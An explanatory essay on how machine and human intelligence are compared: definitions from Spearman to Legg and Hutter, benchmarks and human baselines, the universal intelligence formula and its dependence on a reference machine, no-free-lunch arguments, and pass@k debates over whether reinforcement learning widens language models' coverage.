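# Measuring AI against human intelligence: definitions, metrics and what each one captures

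## What a comparison between machine and human intelligence has to settle

A comparison between machine and human intelligence is a claim that a computer system is more capable than people, less capable, or about as capable, over some range of mental tasks. AI researchers have made such claims since the field began, and companies now make them about their products. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might have arrived, or be close, with its new model Astra. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, pointed out that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. People can therefore agree about everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

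Any claim that compares machine and human intelligence depends on four steps. Someone starts with a notion of intelligence, such as the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, chooses tasks to represent it, turns performance on those tasks into a score, and compares the machine's score with that of a group of people. No step automatically determines the next. In *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) illustrated this by imagining two football coaches, a boxing promoter and a golf writer on a committee ordered to devise a test of athletic ability. The test had to take no more than an hour, suit large numbers of men at once, and measure each man's true capacity for his whole career. The committee would have to decide whether sprinting counts for more than putting, because the meaning of "athletic" doesn't settle the question.

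### A short history of the definitions

Modern testing of human intelligence goes back to a statistical finding from 1904. In *General Intelligence*, the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared the standing of 22 preparatory-school boys in Classics, French, English, mathematics, music and the ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart. For each pair of these measures he computed a correlation, a number that is 1 when two measures line up perfectly and 0 when they show no such relationship. Every correlation was positive. The highest was 0.83, between Classics and French, and even music and mathematics had a correlation of 0.51. Spearman concluded that all these abilities drew on some "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", which psychologists now call the g factor. A short test is useful in large part because of this pattern, since a person's results on one set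 of tasks help predict how they would do on tasks they weren't given.

In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the American psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test." Critics of psychometrics still quote the line as an admission of circularity, since psychologists end up checking intelligence tests against other intelligence tests. Boring meant it as a starting point until further observation allowed a broader definition, and he wished his profession had picked a more technical word. He also warned against mistaking the score for the whole mind, noting that the army had competent surgeons who rated low on its tests.

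Boring noted in passing that an animal's success in a maze reflects some special ability as well as any general ability, so the maze does not count as an intelligence test until observed correlations tie it to intelligence. The same is true of a chess problem set to a computer.

In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) tried to do without a definition of "think". He argued that if the word's meaning lay in common usage, one would have to answer "Can machines think?" with an opinion poll, which he found absurd. He replaced the question with the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. The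 man's success rate is therefore the standard the machine has to meet, which builds a comparison with people into the rules. But the game tests only whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, so a machine could outperform people at everything else and still fail.

By the late 1990s machines were beating people at particular tasks, and some researchers found the successes narrow. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov, and chess was all it could do. What these researchers missed was general capability: competence over a wide range of tasks, including tasks for which nobody had specially prepared the system. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes "AGI" as their attempt to get back to the field's original goal. (Joanna Bryson, who was also working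 in AI at the time, remembers the term as a put-down of everyone else's research.)

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" has two separate origins. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security. His definition, as reproduced on AI Stack Exchange, covers systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that reason with general knowledge, and that could serve in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. It therefore combines the machine's internal properties with its practical uses. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who did not know of Gubrud's article, was looking for a book title, and his former employee Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel says he liked the echo of the g factor. He concedes that no real system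 will ever be totally general, and that nobody has a totally clear idea what "intelligence" means.

Legg went on to work on that last difficulty with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about 70 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Some barely overlap. The psychologist Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, while for the AI researcher Roger Schank it meant getting better over time. Legg and Hutter still saw common features. Intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment (anything the agent acts on and receives observations and rewards from, such as a game or a job), it has to do with success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts when goals and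 environments change. They summarized these features as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They argued that some definitions are more concise, precise and general than others, but did not present theirs as the one correct definition.

### From tasks to scores

Researchers usually measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) assembles 544 prompts that people should find easy. One is a picture of coffee mugs with a question about how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

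Benchmarks become saturated when systems score so near the top that the scores no longer distinguish them. ARC-AGI-2, a collection of visual puzzles meant to be new to whoever attempts them, is well on the way to saturation. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in the benchmark's annual competition rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a single year. A score of 91% leaves little room for a better system to score higher.

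A score also depends on the setup around the model, so it is incomplete without a description of that setup. The follow-up benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, places a system in small interactive environments without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the organization's standard harness, the software that lets a model carry notes forward as it plays. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%, but according to Faisal it did so only with a special test setup.

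To compare machines with people, researchers need a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people, under stated conditions, on the same tasks as the machine. For ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, its creator Alek Safar gave 180 clock faces to eleven AI models and five people, and the people got 89.1% right (Illingworth, 2026, *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*). Five people is a small sample, but testing them is still much better than assuming that everyone can tell the time, which would presumably have put the human score near 100%.

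The remaining term is validity, which is how well a score reflects the ability its users take it to measure. When a law graduate passes the bar exam, for example, an employer can reasonably expect other competences that the exam didn't test. Mitchell objects in the Scientific American article that this expectation may fail for a machine with the same mark, because the exam can't distinguish a system that is repeating its training data from one that can learn and adapt. The same exam might therefore be valid for people but not for language models.

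Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, explains that a modern IQ gives a person's distance from the average of a reference group. The scale sets that average at 100 and has no zero, so a score of 140 is not twice a score of 70. Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, complained that numerical results make an intelligence test look like a foot rule, which works equally well on soldiers and bricks. A language model isn't a member of the reference group, so a reported IQ of 140 can mean at most that the model did as well on the test as a person with that score would have done. It doesn't establish whether the model shares that person's other abilities.

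### A proof and a clock face

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes the hypothesis, which dates from 1859, as a tight bound on how far the actual count of prime numbers can stray from the standard estimate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that there was no conventional paper in English. Alpöge instead published 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. By then dozens of people had compiled the code,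 two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separate proof checkers had accepted it.

Alpöge steered the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Strictly speaking, the result is therefore joint work, though mathematicians working without such a system had failed for 167 years.

In September 2026 the best model on ClockBench read 66.7% of the clock faces correctly, more than twenty points behind the five people. The gap is closing fast, since the best model a year earlier had managed 13.3%, but models also fail at other easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues published Humanity's First Exam four days after the Riemann proof. The top five models got 96% to 98% of its easy prompts right on a single try. The prompts come in families of four closely related questions, and when a model had to get a whole family right to earn credit,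 the same five averaged 85.8%. Across all the models tested, 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception.

People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, as Spearman found, so an impressive feat is decent evidence of a person's competence elsewhere. Nobody would expect a person who can help prove the Riemann hypothesis to misread one clock in three. In current AI systems, abilities are much less closely linked. That makes it hard to say whether such a system is more intelligent than a human, and the answer depends on three choices that recur with almost every metric.

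One question is whether to count results, efficiency or inner abilities. Legg and Hutter's collection has definitions of each kind. Marvin Minsky defined intelligence as "the ability to solve hard problems", and by that standard the proof is about as strong as evidence gets. Ray Kurzweil defined it as the optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. By that standard the resources used also matter, and the AGI researcher Joscha Bach, whom Musser interviewed, criticizes current systems for having to consume the entire internet before they can do anything. The dictionary definitions mostly list faculties such as memory, reasoning and understanding. If intelligence is a set of faculties, the misread clock matters because it points to a weakness in perception that could affect many other tasks.

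The result also depends on how much weight each domain gets. Suppose a test has two parts. The first consists of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, where the machine gets 100 and the person gets 0. The second is ClockBench, with the scores above. If mathematics makes up a share *w* of the total, the machine scores 100*w* + 66.7(1 − *w*) and the person scores 89.1(1 − *w*). The machine wins whenever *w* is greater than about 0.18. At *w* = 0.1 the person wins, even though the scores on each part are the same.

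Real definitions of AGI also set such weights, usually without writing them down as numbers. OpenAI's charter counts "economically valuable work". A 2023 framework from Google DeepMind leaves out physical tasks, while the "coffee test", often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that these choices are judgments about what is worth doing, which their proponents tend to present as technical decisions. That seems right about the weights, but it doesn't apply to the separate scores, because the 66.7% on clock faces doesn't depend on how much anyone cares about clocks.

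The last choice is which humans to use. The DeepMind framework rates a system as "emerging" AGI if it equals or somewhat exceeds an unskilled human over a wide range of nonphysical tasks, but Scientific American observes that it provides no way to establish the human skill levels for the comparison. The choice can matter a great deal, depending on the task. An unskilled adult, a professional in the relevant field and the world's best specialist might all read a clock equally well but perform very differently on a problem in number theory. A model could easily beat the unskilled adult on most written tasks and lose to the professional on many of them. No human would meet a standard that required matching the best specialist in every field.

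## Intelligence as success across many environments

Legg and Hutter summarized the 70 definitions of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This summary doesn't specify which environments to include or how much each one should count. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) specifies both in a formula that gives any agent a single number, whether the agent is a program or a person pressing keys.

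The formula assumes a simple loop. The agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, winning both coins if it is right. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, a good agent works this out after some rounds and changes its guess. The agent's only aim is to collect reward, so a tester can set almost any task by deciding what earns reward, without having to explain the task in words. (A different measure, optimization power, starts from the agent's own ranking of outcomes.)

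### The formula

The universal intelligence of an agent is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far, and $\mu$ is one environment. $E$ is the set of all environments, including ones that involve chance, that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity in bits, and $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight given to its expected reward. The score $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the sum of the expected rewards, each multiplied by its weight.

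The limit on total reward avoids an arbitrary choice about how much to favor early reward over later reward. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another averages 0.2 during 80 rounds of experimenting and then earns 1.0 every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent has 90 and the experimenter has 36, but after 1,000 rounds the experimenter is ahead by 936 to 900. Researchers usually settle such cases with a discount rate, which shrinks rewards by a fixed proportion for each round of delay, but the choice of rate can change which agent scores higher. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition without such an adjustable setting, so they admitted only environments whose total reward can't exceed 1. Each environment then has its own trade-off between early and late reward built in, and none can contribute an infinite amount to the sum.

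$K$ stands for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A long string of coin flips almost always has high complexity, since no program much shorter than the string will produce it. An environment's complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes how it responds to the agent. Program length depends on the programming language, so the definition needs a fixed reference machine, an idealized computer on which all the programs run.

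There are infinitely many environments, so it is mathematically impossible to give them all the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight to match Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests already rely on this principle. People asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. To reward agents, on average, for expecting simple patterns, Legg and Hutter halved an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity.

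An environment can be complex in this sense without being difficult. It could have extremely intricate workings and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. The appeal to Occam's razor also has critics. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but not this way of weighting them.

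A small example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 10 bits. Agent A earns 0.5 in the simple one and a perfect 1.0 in the complex one, while agent B earns 0.6 and 0. The weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024, so A scores 0.5/8 + 1/1,024, or about 0.0635, and B scores 0.6/8, or 0.075. B ranks higher, even though it is only slightly better in the simple environment and earns nothing in the complex one.

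On a different reference machine, the two complexities could be swapped. A would then score about 0.1255 and B about 0.0006, which puts A ahead by a factor of more than 200. A would also be ahead without a full swap if the gap between the two complexities shrank from 7 bits to 3.

### Where particular agents rank

Deep Blue scores poorly on this measure because chess is a single environment with a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of the reward each action has brought after each observation and usually repeats the best one. That seems right for a measure of general capability. As they point out, Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would need its engineers to reprogram it.

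AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no computer can run, gets the highest possible score. At each step, it considers every computable environment that fits what has happened so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Its top score is by construction, because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from the equations for AIXI.

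Legg and Hutter could not place a human on their scale. People would presumably spot and exploit the patterns in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialized for processing sensory input. Legg and Hutter wondered whether a person might score no higher than some machine learning algorithms, and said finding out would require experiments.

### The choice of reference machine

The choice of machine matters little for Kolmogorov complexity itself. Any universal machine can run a translator for another machine's programs, so switching machines changes $K$ by no more than the length of the translator, which is negligible for a file of a billion bits. In the formula for universal intelligence, however, $K$ appears in an exponent, so a 10-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 1,024. The environments with the largest weights have a complexity of only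 a few bits.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change with the reference machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how severe the effect can be. They take any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. A version of AIXI that uses this machine will follow the policy as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so, and it therefore never learns that departing would not actually end its rewards.

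On such a machine's scale, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Conversely, a version of AIXI built around a badly chosen machine can score close to the minimum on an ordinary machine's scale. Leike and Hutter note that in a bit-prediction task, it could get stuck with a policy that is right one time in three, which is worse than flipping a coin.

Pure prediction doesn't have this problem. A predictor sees the right answer after every guess, so bad initial assumptions lead to only a limited number of mistakes. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), states that changing the machine adds at most a constant number of prediction errors, but that for AIXI "there can be no invariance theorem".

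Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the machines in these proofs are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to find one by comparing how easily machines simulate each other, but the stable distribution he was looking for turned out not to exist. One could also require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but someone would have to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory". A universal intelligence score therefore has meaning only relative to the machine used to define it, and two people who disagree about the machine can disagree about which agent is smarter without either being mistaken.

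### What the formula leaves out

Even with the machine fixed, nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Legg and Hutter compare this problem to defining randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although no finite set of tests can check for every regularity. The comparison is a fair defense of the definition, but it doesn't help anyone compare an actual machine with a person.

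The measure also ignores how much computation an agent uses. The environment waits for the agent to finish each turn, so a machine that spends a century on each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves in a second. Legg and Hutter chose this deliberately, because they regard resource limits as "either superfluous, or wrong" in a definition of intelligence. They argue that if every physical machine has limited resources anyway, there is no need to mention them, and that if someone invented a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human abilities wouldn't count as more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. They also accept that a gigantic table of precomputed answers would count as intelligent if it worked. Leike and Hutter later showed that a table storing enough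 of AIXI's opening moves can get arbitrarily close to the top score.

The rat is a good argument about brain size but a weaker one about speed. Outside turn-based games, the world keeps moving while an agent thinks, and a slow agent misses opportunities. The score does at least depend on how quickly an agent learns from experience, since rounds spent on mistakes usually cost reward. (François Chollet's measure, by contrast, makes the efficiency of learning the definition of intelligence.)

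### A test made of random programs

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a version that a computer can run, called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Their reference machine was an extended form of BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. They generated BF programs at random, used each one as an environment, and averaged the rewards that an agent collected. Generating programs bit by bit weights the environments automatically, because each extra bit halves the chance of getting a particular program. Some programs never stop, and no general method can identify all of them in advance, so Legg and Veness discarded any program that exceeded 1,000 computation steps in a round. They also ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that acting at random scores zero on average.

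For most of the agents, each test used 10,000 sampled programs. In runs of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked as expected. The random agent scored lowest, followed by one that only tracks the average reward of each action. Three variants of Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation, scored higher. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation to AIXI, scored highest. In shorter runs MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, apparently because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn.

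The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape, the order of the outputs or the computation limit. But these were minor variations on one machine, and the researchers tried no other. The evidence for validity is also thin, since it consists of simple programs ranking in the order the researchers expected.

No person took the AIQ test, but people have taken two related tests. The C-test, by José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague, consists of letter series such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m), graded by a computable form of complexity. According to Legg and Hutter, it gave intuitively reasonable results for humans. It tests only pattern recognition, because test-takers never have to act on anything. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues used an interactive test, with small artificial environments of three, six or nine randomly connected states.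 Legg and Veness report that people did no better on it than the simplest kind of Q-learning, which uses a table.

Legg and Veness suspect that the result comes mainly from the chosen environments, because randomly generated patterns suit algorithms better than they suit people. One could also conclude that people are not especially intelligent in the universal sense. In theory, they write, a complex enough reference machine could avoid this bias toward algorithms by making the measure a simulation of reality, in which each challenge is as likely as it is in the real world. They considered such a machine far harder to build and used a simple one.

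### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems show why treating all possible problems equally fails as a way to avoid choosing weights. Suppose there are three closed boxes, each of which may or may not contain a prize, which gives eight possible arrangements. If someone opens two boxes and finds a prize in both, two arrangements remain, one with a prize in the third box and one without. When all eight arrangements are equally likely, the contents of the opened boxes reveal nothing about the closed one.

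Wolpert and Macready proved the general version in 1997. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) describes it as a result about searching a finite set of options for the one with the best value. If no method tries the same option twice and performance is averaged equally over every possible assignment of values to options, no search method does better than picking at random. A method that always moves toward better values finds the best option no faster, on average, than one that always moves toward worse values.

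Some critics took this to mean that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter correctly replied that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because it doesn't weight all problems equally. Almost all the problems in an equal-weights average have no pattern to find, whereas weights that favor short programs favor problems with structure.

How much this helps depends on the kind of task. Everitt and colleagues proved that some search methods have an advantage under simplicity-based weights, but that the advantage is limited, since no computable method can do much better than random. The outlook is better for learning from data. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points to theoretical results in which a preference for simple answers is enough to learn from simple data. How much the no-free-lunch theorems matter in practice therefore depends on what real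 problems are like.

### General relative to what?

Chollet, who created the Keras deep learning library, argued in 2017 that there is "no such thing as 'general' intelligence" and cited the no-free-lunch theorem as proof. The dispute resumed in December 2025, when the computer scientist Yann LeCun dismissed the idea of general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*.

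LeCun and three coauthors then made the case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that people are specialists who can't see their own blind spots. They note that Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, yet it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better. Hassabis and Elon Musk had objected that the brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

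They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as "Not Feasible" because nothing with finite resources could perform strongly across all computable environments. This is a reasonable objection to universal intelligence as a goal for engineers, but a weaker one to its use as a measure, because an agent can have a score without doing well in every environment.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) formalizes this idea by defining AGI only relative to a set of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a way of scoring performance and a budget of resources. The proof that the distribution matters uses an agent that succeeds at one task and fails at another. The agent can pass if the first task has all the probability, but it fails if the second does. Changing the weights on mathematics and clock reading is a less extreme version of the same change.

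Majumdar also overstates the result by claiming that "arbitrarily small" changes to the task distribution can destroy an agent's generality. The proof adds a task that the agent fails and makes it common enough that the agent exceeds the permitted failure rate. If an agent never fails on the current distribution and is allowed to fail 5% of the time, it stops counting as general only if the change is larger than 5%. A much smaller change can disqualify an agent that is already at the limit, but this is true of any pass/fail threshold.

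Intelligence does depend on the distribution of environments, but not every distribution is equally relevant. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). Our universe is full of regularities, so not all sequences of events are equally likely, and some methods exploit a much wider range of those regularities than others.

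He illustrates this with ways of predicting coin flips. The narrowest always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for a coin with that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession is more general. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it puts the chance of heads at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), so it can learn the bias of any coin, and after a couple of hundred flips it does about as well on the 73% coin as the rule designed for it. A person can also spot a repeating pattern such as HTTHTTHTT, where Laplace's rule would converge on a one-in-three chance of heads for every flip. Solomonoff induction, which AIXI extends from prediction to action, is more general still. It can learn any sequence that a compact program generates, but it requires far too much computation to run. If the coin turns out to be fair, the more general methods lose very little.

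Yudkowsky's other example is the Moon. Evolution did not prepare people for it, but they can function there because past experience still helps them predict the future, as it does on Earth. An octopus could not function there, so humans are more general than octopuses in a sense that matters in this universe, even if both would be helpless in a universe without regularities.

If the distribution over environments comes from the actual world, however, its weights needn't match Legg and Hutter's. Hibbard illustrates this in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) by comparing AIXI with Google's self-driving car. The car's software starts with a good deal of knowledge about our surroundings, and a sensible passenger would choose it over AIXI, although it would do worse in environments unrelated to driving.

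People and current AI systems are also hard to rank because each is better at some tasks. Yudkowsky's predictors are easier to rank, since each one can do nearly everything that the one below it can, and more. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, while people still read clock faces better than the best models do. Whether people or AI models succeed more often depends on how often each kind of task comes up, and in the real world a number theorist faces a different mix of tasks from a watchmaker.

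## Intelligence as coverage of a search space

Universal intelligence adds up how well an agent does in each environment. Coverage instead measures intelligence by how much of a space of possibilities a system can reach, whether those possibilities are solutions to one problem or whole kinds of task. How much it can reach depends on its budget, since a system with unlimited time could try everything.

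"Coverage" can refer to how many candidates a system examines, to the share of problems it solves within a set number of attempts, or to the share of a space of tasks it can handle. A system can score very high on one of these measures and very low on another. For example, a program that tries every code on a four-digit lock examines up to 10,000 candidates, far more than a locksmith would. With 10,000 attempts it opens every lock of this kind, but with three attempts it opens about one in 3,300. It covers very little of any broader space of tasks, because it can only open these locks.

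### How many candidates a system examines

Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions per second in its 1997 match against Kasparov. A grandmaster examines perhaps three per second, following a few promising moves for several turns each. Deep Blue examined more than 60 million times as many positions but won the six-game match by only one point, 3½ to 2½, because Kasparov was far better at choosing which moves to examine.

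A given chess program usually plays better when it examines more positions. Between players who choose their candidates differently, however, the count mainly measures effort. Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, use the familiar example of a monkey at a keyboard, which would eventually produce the works of Shakespeare by typing at random. The number of texts it got through would be enormous, and it still wouldn't understand a word. (Optimization power, by contrast, depends on how improbable a good outcome was, however many options the agent examined.)

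Counting the candidates a person examines requires a way to observe them. Psychologists can ask chess players to think aloud, but players report only the moves they are aware of considering. A typical position has 30 or more legal moves, and a grandmaster dismisses most of them without conscious thought. Researchers would have to decide whether to count those moves as examined.

### What share of problems it solves in k attempts

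Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over all the problems in a benchmark. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability *p*, then for that problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Suppose model A has a 1% chance of solving any problem on each try, while model B solves 40% of the problems every time and the rest never. With one try per problem, B solves 40% and A about 1%. A overtakes B at 51 tries, and at 1,000 tries it solves nearly 100% of the problems while B still solves 40%. Which model is better depends on how much harm a failure does. A is more useful when a computer can check each attempt, as in the search for a Lean proof. For landing a plane, A is unusable, and B is usable only for the 40% of landings it can manage.

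Researchers estimate pass@k by drawing *n* attempts, counting the *c* correct ones, and working out what share of all possible groups of *k* attempts would contain at least one success:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, pass@5 comes to 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

Guessing also raises scores when *k* is large. Many of these studies use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the right answer to about 64% of the problems within 1,024 tries. Code is harder to guess because a program has to pass a set of tests.

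The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. A language model can start afresh each time, but a person remembers the last attempt, learns from it and gets tired. A tester could give one attempt each to *k* different people, but that would measure the coverage of a group. Alternatively, the tester could let both the person and the model learn between attempts, but the result would no longer be pass@k in the usual sense.

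### Does reinforcement learning widen coverage?

Pass@k is central to a dispute about how language models improve. A base model has learned only to predict text. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of output more likely. Models trained this way do much better on a single try. Researchers disagree about whether they can also solve problems the base model could not, or only produce more often the solutions it could already generate.

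*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued for the second view. It compared base and trained versions of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) on mathematics benchmarks, with *k* as high as 1,024. The trained models solved more problems with one try, but the base models overtook them at some point in the tens or hundreds of tries. In one experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, training raised pass@1 on unseen olympiad-level problems from 10.2% to 28.3% but lowered pass@256 from 69.1% to 63.9%. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Results on code and visual problems were similar.

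Later results on other models often agree. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but cut pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 school-level problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training. Given 64 tries at each, the base model solved all 29.

One objection is that the base models were partly guessing. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter version of pass@k, which requires both the reasoning and the answer to be correct, and reports that training helps at every *k* by this measure. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem and read the solutions to the hardest problems. They found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems that the base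 model solved on a benchmark of school-level problems, and for 5 of 6 on AIME. These samples are small, but together with the results on code they make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole pattern. Guessing may well inflate the base models' AIME scores at large *k*, however.

The totals also hide gains and losses on individual problems. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that a trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 5.4% of problems that its base model had missed in 256 tries, and lost 6.3% that the base model had solved. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why losses tend to exceed gains. Training typically uses about eight attempts per problem. If one of them succeeds, the model's chance per try is probably around one in eight, which already makes success within 256 tries virtually certain. More training on that problem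 can't raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

The improved training method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is just three more of the exam's 30 problems. On a larger set of olympiad problems, the method only matched the base model's 78.5%.

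Some apparent gains are also luck. A base model that solves a problem once in 300 tries will miss it in all 256 tries about 43% of the time, and the problem then looks new when the trained model solves it. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) allows for this by subtracting the problems that only the base model solved. Across 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, newly solved problems that the starting model had missed in all eight tries added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score on any set. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, just 3.5% held up when Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions. Part of the ordinary pass@1 gain didn't come from better reasoning either. When answer length was tightly limited, most of the change came from whether the model finished within the limit.

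Coverage grows more clearly when the model gets outside help. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that standard training has nothing to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails, because all the attempts get the same reward. They supplied a teacher's worked solutions for 20 problems near the model's limit, then applied reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five models, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The new models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had failed in 256 tries, but failed 38 that the base models had solved. Yue and colleagues had also found that coverage grew when a model learned from a stronger model's solutions.

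Even plain reinforcement learning gave uneven results in Cai and colleagues' tests. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, which beat the version with a teacher, but it cut Llama's score on another mathematics benchmark from 73.6% to 55.4%. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) cites reports that longer training, or training on tasks with many rounds of interaction, can take a model past its base model's limit.

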